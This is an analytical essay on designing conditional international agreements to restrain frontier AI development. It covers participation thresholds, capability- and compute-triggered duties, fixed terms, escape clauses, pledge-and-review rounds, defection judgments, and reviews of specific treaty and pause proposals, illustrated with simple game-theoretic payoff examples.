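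### Waiting for enough rivals to join

A company that signs first may end up being the only one restraining itself. A participation threshold removes that risk, because the commitment doesn't bind anyone until enough companies have signed.

A participation threshold also discourages free-riding. Suppose each of six developers loses 3 units by restraining itself, and its restraint gives all six, itself included, 1 unit each. If all six restrain themselves, each gets 6 − 3 = 3. A developer that stays out while the other five restrain themselves gets 5, so without a threshold it stays out. If the agreement takes effect only when all six join, staying out leaves everyone with 0, so each prefers to join. Harstad (2020), in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, makes the same point about climate treaties.

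A threshold of six also gives every developer a veto. The Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, could take effect only if countries responsible for 55 per cent of industrial countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions ratified it. After the United States refused, the treaty could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified it in late 2004, several months after the European Union agreed to support Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization. Lowering the threshold weakens the veto but brings back free-riding. With a threshold of four, the four members get 1 each and the two outsiders get 4 each, so every developer would rather be an outsider.

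A membership threshold helps most if the shock comes before the agreement starts. A strong rival that appears after the agreement starts doesn't count towards the threshold unless the drafters define the required members by their capabilities instead of by name.

### Duties that begin with a capability

Suppose developers expect a dangerous capability in about 2029 and agree to outside testing from January of that year. If the capability arrives in 2027, nobody has to test for it until 2029. If it arrives in 2032, developers pay for three years of tests they did not need. A duty to test that starts when a model reaches the capability avoids both errors, and companies give up little by accepting it while the capability is still distant.

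The difficulty is measuring safety. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that evaluators cannot yet certify that a system is safe, and that rewording a prompt can significantly change a test result. It also cites Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be harmless. For example, a model that can answer questions about biology cannot necessarily help an amateur build a weapon.

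Many proposals therefore use training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, as a first filter. Outsiders can count chips more easily than they can measure a model's skills. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set their lowest thresholds between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations.

Any fixed computing threshold goes out of date. If better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given capability every year (an invented rate), a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take a quarter as many in two years and fall below a threshold of 10²⁶. One proposal is for governments to review the threshold every year, and other researchers suggest every couple of months. But each review reopens the negotiation, and by then companies know better who would gain from a higher or lower number.

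### A fixed term

*Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) models states that do not know how an agreement will divide its benefits. They can sign for a limited term, learn who gains, and then renegotiate. The more uncertain the division, the more likely they are to want a limited term.

Imagine an agreement worth a combined 10 a year to two developers. One will gain 12 a year and the other will lose 2, but neither knows which. Under permanent terms, the loser would lose 2 every year and look for a way out. If the terms expire after a year and the two then split the benefit equally, the worst either can expect is to lose 2 in the first year and gain 5 a year after that.

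This works only if the parties can tell which gains and losses came from the agreement. The loser's −2 might come from a failed product launch, in which case changing the terms would not fix the problem. Koremenos finds that such noise makes a limited term less valuable. AI companies probably face a lot of it because they have frequent launches and chip shortages.

A fixed term can let a leader and a fast follower sign the same agreement, as it did with the International Coffee Agreement of 1962. Brazil and Colombia wanted export quotas that preserved their dominance, while African producers, whose harvests were growing rapidly, wanted room to expand.

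Koremenos's main case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which had an initial term of 25 years. According to *Networked Nonproliferation*, America's European allies demanded the limit because they worried about the treaty's effects on their security and economies. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely.

International agreements often have fixed terms. In a random sample described in Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law*, just over half of environmental agreements and more than 80 per cent of economic ones do. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* reports that states use fixed terms more when uncertainty is greater. These findings concern what states choose, so they do not establish that fixed-term agreements survive shocks better.

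An expiry date is itself an anticipated shock, and parties who expect restraint to end then may abandon it earlier. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, adds that developers who expected no renewal would use the last months to prepare for a sprint. The risk depends heavily on what happens if the parties disagree about renewal. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1995 conference could only extend the treaty indefinitely or for further fixed periods, and a majority was enough to decide, so no single state could end the treaty by refusing to renew it.

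The treaty's survival also does not depend on the outcome of its five-yearly reviews. According to SWP's *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!*, the 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without consensus, yet the treaty remains resilient.

### A price on leaving

Most trade agreements contain an escape clause, a term that lets a party suspend or loosen its commitment under stated conditions. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, explain that governments include one because they cannot foresee when a struggling industry will press them for protection. The clause lets a government under severe pressure accept a penalty, protect the industry for a while and then return to the agreement, rather than break the agreement, which may then collapse.

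The price of using an escape clause has to be high enough to deter developers from using it in ordinary periods, but low enough that they prefer it to leaving the agreement. In the payoff table from the first section, a developer with a discount factor of 0.9 gains 2 from a breach and loses 18 over all later periods. Suppose a one-off shock raises the gain to 22. Without an escape clause, the developer breaches and comes out 4 ahead, and the agreement ends. If it can pay 10 to race for one period, it comes out 12 ahead and both developers then return to restraint. If the price were 1, the developer would pay it even in ordinary periods to gain 2, and if the price were above 18, it would do better to leave for good.

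In Rosendorff and Milner's model, the other party tolerates the use of an escape clause because it may someday need the clause too. The party that uses the clause openly accepts a loss to preserve its reputation, so an institution only has to confirm the loss and tell the others, and doesn't need the power to punish. AI developers could forfeit a deposit or delay their next release. By contrast, the terms in company frameworks that deal with careless rivals require an announcement at most, so a developer that invokes them loses almost nothing.

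An escape clause that carries a penalty also fails if there is an easier way out. Governments that use the main escape clause in world trade rules have to compensate the exporters they harm or face retaliation. They can avoid this by accusing foreign sellers of dumping goods at unfairly low prices, and Rosendorff and Milner report that governments had used the anti-dumping rules more than 2,000 times since 1970. If an AI agreement had both an escape clause with a penalty and a vague exception for national security, governments would probably use the exception.

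Early signing is less risky if a party can leave a bad rule with only a small loss. In the earlier example, a rule was equally likely to be worth 4 or −2. Cutting the loss from a bad rule to 0.5 raised the value of signing now from 1 to 1.75, so signing beat waiting once the chance of losing the agreement in the meantime exceeded 12.5 per cent. More generally, if leaving a bad rule limits the loss to c, where c is at most 2, the cutoff is c/4. With an invented 5 per cent chance each month of losing the agreement, the total chance passes 12.5 per cent after about 2.6 months, so a party with this exit should wait no longer than that, compared with 13.5 months without one.

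But parties can also use the same exit to leave a good rule. Let x be the chance that someone does so and ends the agreement before it has produced anything. Signing is then worth 0.5 × 4 × (1 − x) − 0.5 × 0.5. Once x exceeds 37.5 per cent, this is less than 1, the value of signing with no exit. Drafters could reduce this danger by making exit easy only when an independent reviewer finds that the rule does not work.

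### Pledges in regular rounds

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own climate target and makes a new pledge every five years. This arrangement, called pledge-and-review, lets countries adjust as technology and rivals change. Under the Kyoto Protocol, countries instead bargained over everyone's targets together.

Countries that choose their own targets may promise very little. In an earlier version of *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (2018), Harstad models parties that propose their own contributions at the same time and face a delay if anyone rejects the result. If everyone knew exactly how patient the others were, each could trim its pledge slightly without provoking a rejection, and pledges would fall to what each party would have done anyway. Uncertainty about the others' patience leads parties to offer more, though still less than they would under joint bargaining.

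However, smaller demands attract more members. Harstad measures the weight each party's contribution gives to the others' interests. This weight is 1 under joint bargaining and lower under pledge-and-review. The largest stable group has 1 + 2/weight members, rounded down, so it has three members under joint bargaining and six at a weight of 0.4. The table applies the 2020 formulas to six developers, with the benefit and cost parameters set to 1.

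| Terms | Members | Effort by each | Total effort | Gain for each member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint bargaining, free to stay out | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Own pledges, free to stay out | 6 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| Joint bargaining, in force only if all six join | 6 | 5 | 30 | 12.5 |

Joint bargaining with a participation threshold produces a demanding agreement that gives the best result as long as everyone complies. But a member that cheats for one period saves 12.5 under that agreement and only 2 under its own pledge. By the formula from the section on expected shocks, the demanding agreement needs a discount factor of at least 0.5, while the pledges need only 0.2. Developers with a discount factor of 0.9 could therefore sustain the demanding agreement if the chance per period of a shock that ends its value was at most 44 per cent, and the pledges if it was at most 78 per cent.

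Parties may also neglect the rounds. Finke notes that by September 2025 only 57 of the Paris Agreement's 194 parties had submitted the plans due that February. And a round every five years would be far too slow for AI, because several generations of models can appear in that time.

### Who decides that a condition has been met?

A clause that protects signatories by freeing all of them as soon as one appears to defect becomes more likely to end the agreement as more companies join. Suppose there are six signatories, and each has a 5 per cent chance per year of being judged a defector, independently of the others. The agreement has a 74 per cent chance (0.95⁶) of surviving the first year, a 54 per cent chance of surviving two years and a 21 per cent chance of surviving five, even if every accusation is false. With 16 signatories, the number that first signed in Seoul, it would have only a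 44 per cent chance of lasting a year.

If a second check cut the rate of false accusations to 1 per cent, the agreement would have an 89 per cent chance of surviving two years. The clause could instead release the other signatories only if two appeared to defect in the same year, which would raise the chance of surviving the first year to 97 per cent. Either change would delay the response to a real breach, and there may be little time to respond. A milder clause would suspend one duty until the accused company had been cleared and leave the rest of the agreement in place.

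It also matters who judges whether a commitment has been broken, because a company has reason to overlook its own breach and its rivals have reason to find one. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, all developers pause related work until safeguards are ready. In one version, a single auditor tests every developer's models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that such a scheme may work like an agreement to restrict output, because one company's failed test would stop another's work. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that existing legal protections would only partly cover such agreements. A pause required by law would not have this problem.

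Scholefield and colleagues would leave the decision to public AI safety institutes, which can obtain security clearances and look inside a model. An institute may be able to do this only for models developed in its own country, so governments would have to trust each other's results. A government might also be lenient with a national champion.

Whoever decides needs evidence that the others will accept. Finke points out that accuracy and verifiability usually conflict. Everyone can verify that five years have passed, but the date is a poor measure of the danger. Progress in safety research is a much better measure, but experts would argue about it. A right to withdraw after "extraordinary events" rates poorly on both accuracy and verifiability. North Korea used such a clause to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many states still do not recognise its withdrawal.

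Outsiders can already observe public releases of AI models and, to some extent, chip sales and new data centres. They can't observe a model's capabilities before release, or a halt in training, unless the company gives them access. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) suggests that a lab could, on its own, publish who has the power to stop its work and the point at which it would stop. This would not slow anyone down, but rivals could see if the lab later changed that point.

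### Keeping a newcomer from undoing the agreement

Finke considers a state outside the agreement that starts well behind and then acquires enough chips to train a model at the agreed limit. Members need to be able to leave before that state overtakes them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal. A newcomer that could rent computing power would need less time, and Gan points out that a secret programme also catches up faster as chips accumulate.

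But if members respond to every newcomer by leaving, any newcomer can end the agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) aims its non-proliferation measures mainly at states outside the agreement, beginning with export controls on AI chips and the equipment to make them. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal for member states to restrict trade in AI products with states that don't meet the common standards, much as the Montreal Protocol barred purchases of CFCs from outsiders. Cloud providers could also refuse to serve unlicensed developers.

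These measures could easily protect incumbents from competition, so a small company would have to be able to meet the terms for joining. Within one country, a statute is simpler, because it can cover every developer above a threshold, including companies founded after it passes.

Members can also loosen their restraint gradually. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a forum post, proposes that companies lengthen the interval between major releases a little at a time and shorten it again if an outsider defects. If the interval rises from four months to five, six and then seven, three releases take 18 months instead of 12. Members with a year's lead over an outsider would give up at most half of it before they could change course, whereas a year-long pause might use up all of it. But companies could keep training more capable models between releases, so the rule would also need to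 cover internal development.

### Proposals for conditional AI commitments

The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose is well protected against a capability jump. Its duties begin at a compute threshold that AI safety institutes can revise, and states must halt development if the institutes find an unacceptable risk. The treaty is less well protected against a change of political will, because each state would have to stop its own developers and the listed provisions include no penalty for leaving.

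Finke's proposal relies more on renegotiation. Members would cap training compute for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions under which the cap could safely be relaxed. If members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. They would learn more before fixing the permanent terms, but one member's refusal might be enough to end the agreement, so developers would have reason to prepare for its expiry. A state that withdrew would also suffer little beyond damage to its reputation. Letting a majority renew the agreement and penalising withdrawal would address both weaknesses, though powerful states might then refuse to sign.

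Two other proposals would take effect only if enough parties joined. In June 2026 Anthropic described a possible pause that would require frontier labs in several countries to stop simultaneously and verifiably, according to Fudan University. A company risks little by supporting this, since the pause cannot begin until every essential rival agrees. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* applies the same idea to employees, who would stop work on improving AI models for a set number of months if enough colleagues at every frontier lab also signed. The post doesn't specify how many months or how many signatures. Staff at a single lab could block the stoppage by not signing, and it would fail if companies could replace the absent researchers with other people or with AI systems.

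The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei's September 2026 essay ranks possible international agreements by difficulty. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses would be easiest, tests before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves would be harder still. Compliance with the speed limit would be the hardest to observe, because states would need a shared measure of the pace of progress inside companies and a way to check it.

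*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) favours early agreements that define which capabilities are concerning and discourage secret development. For instance, if the major powers began tracking all AI chips now, hidden data centres would be much less likely. Most of the conditional promises described here would be hard to enforce without such tracking, although tracking alone would not restrain anyone.
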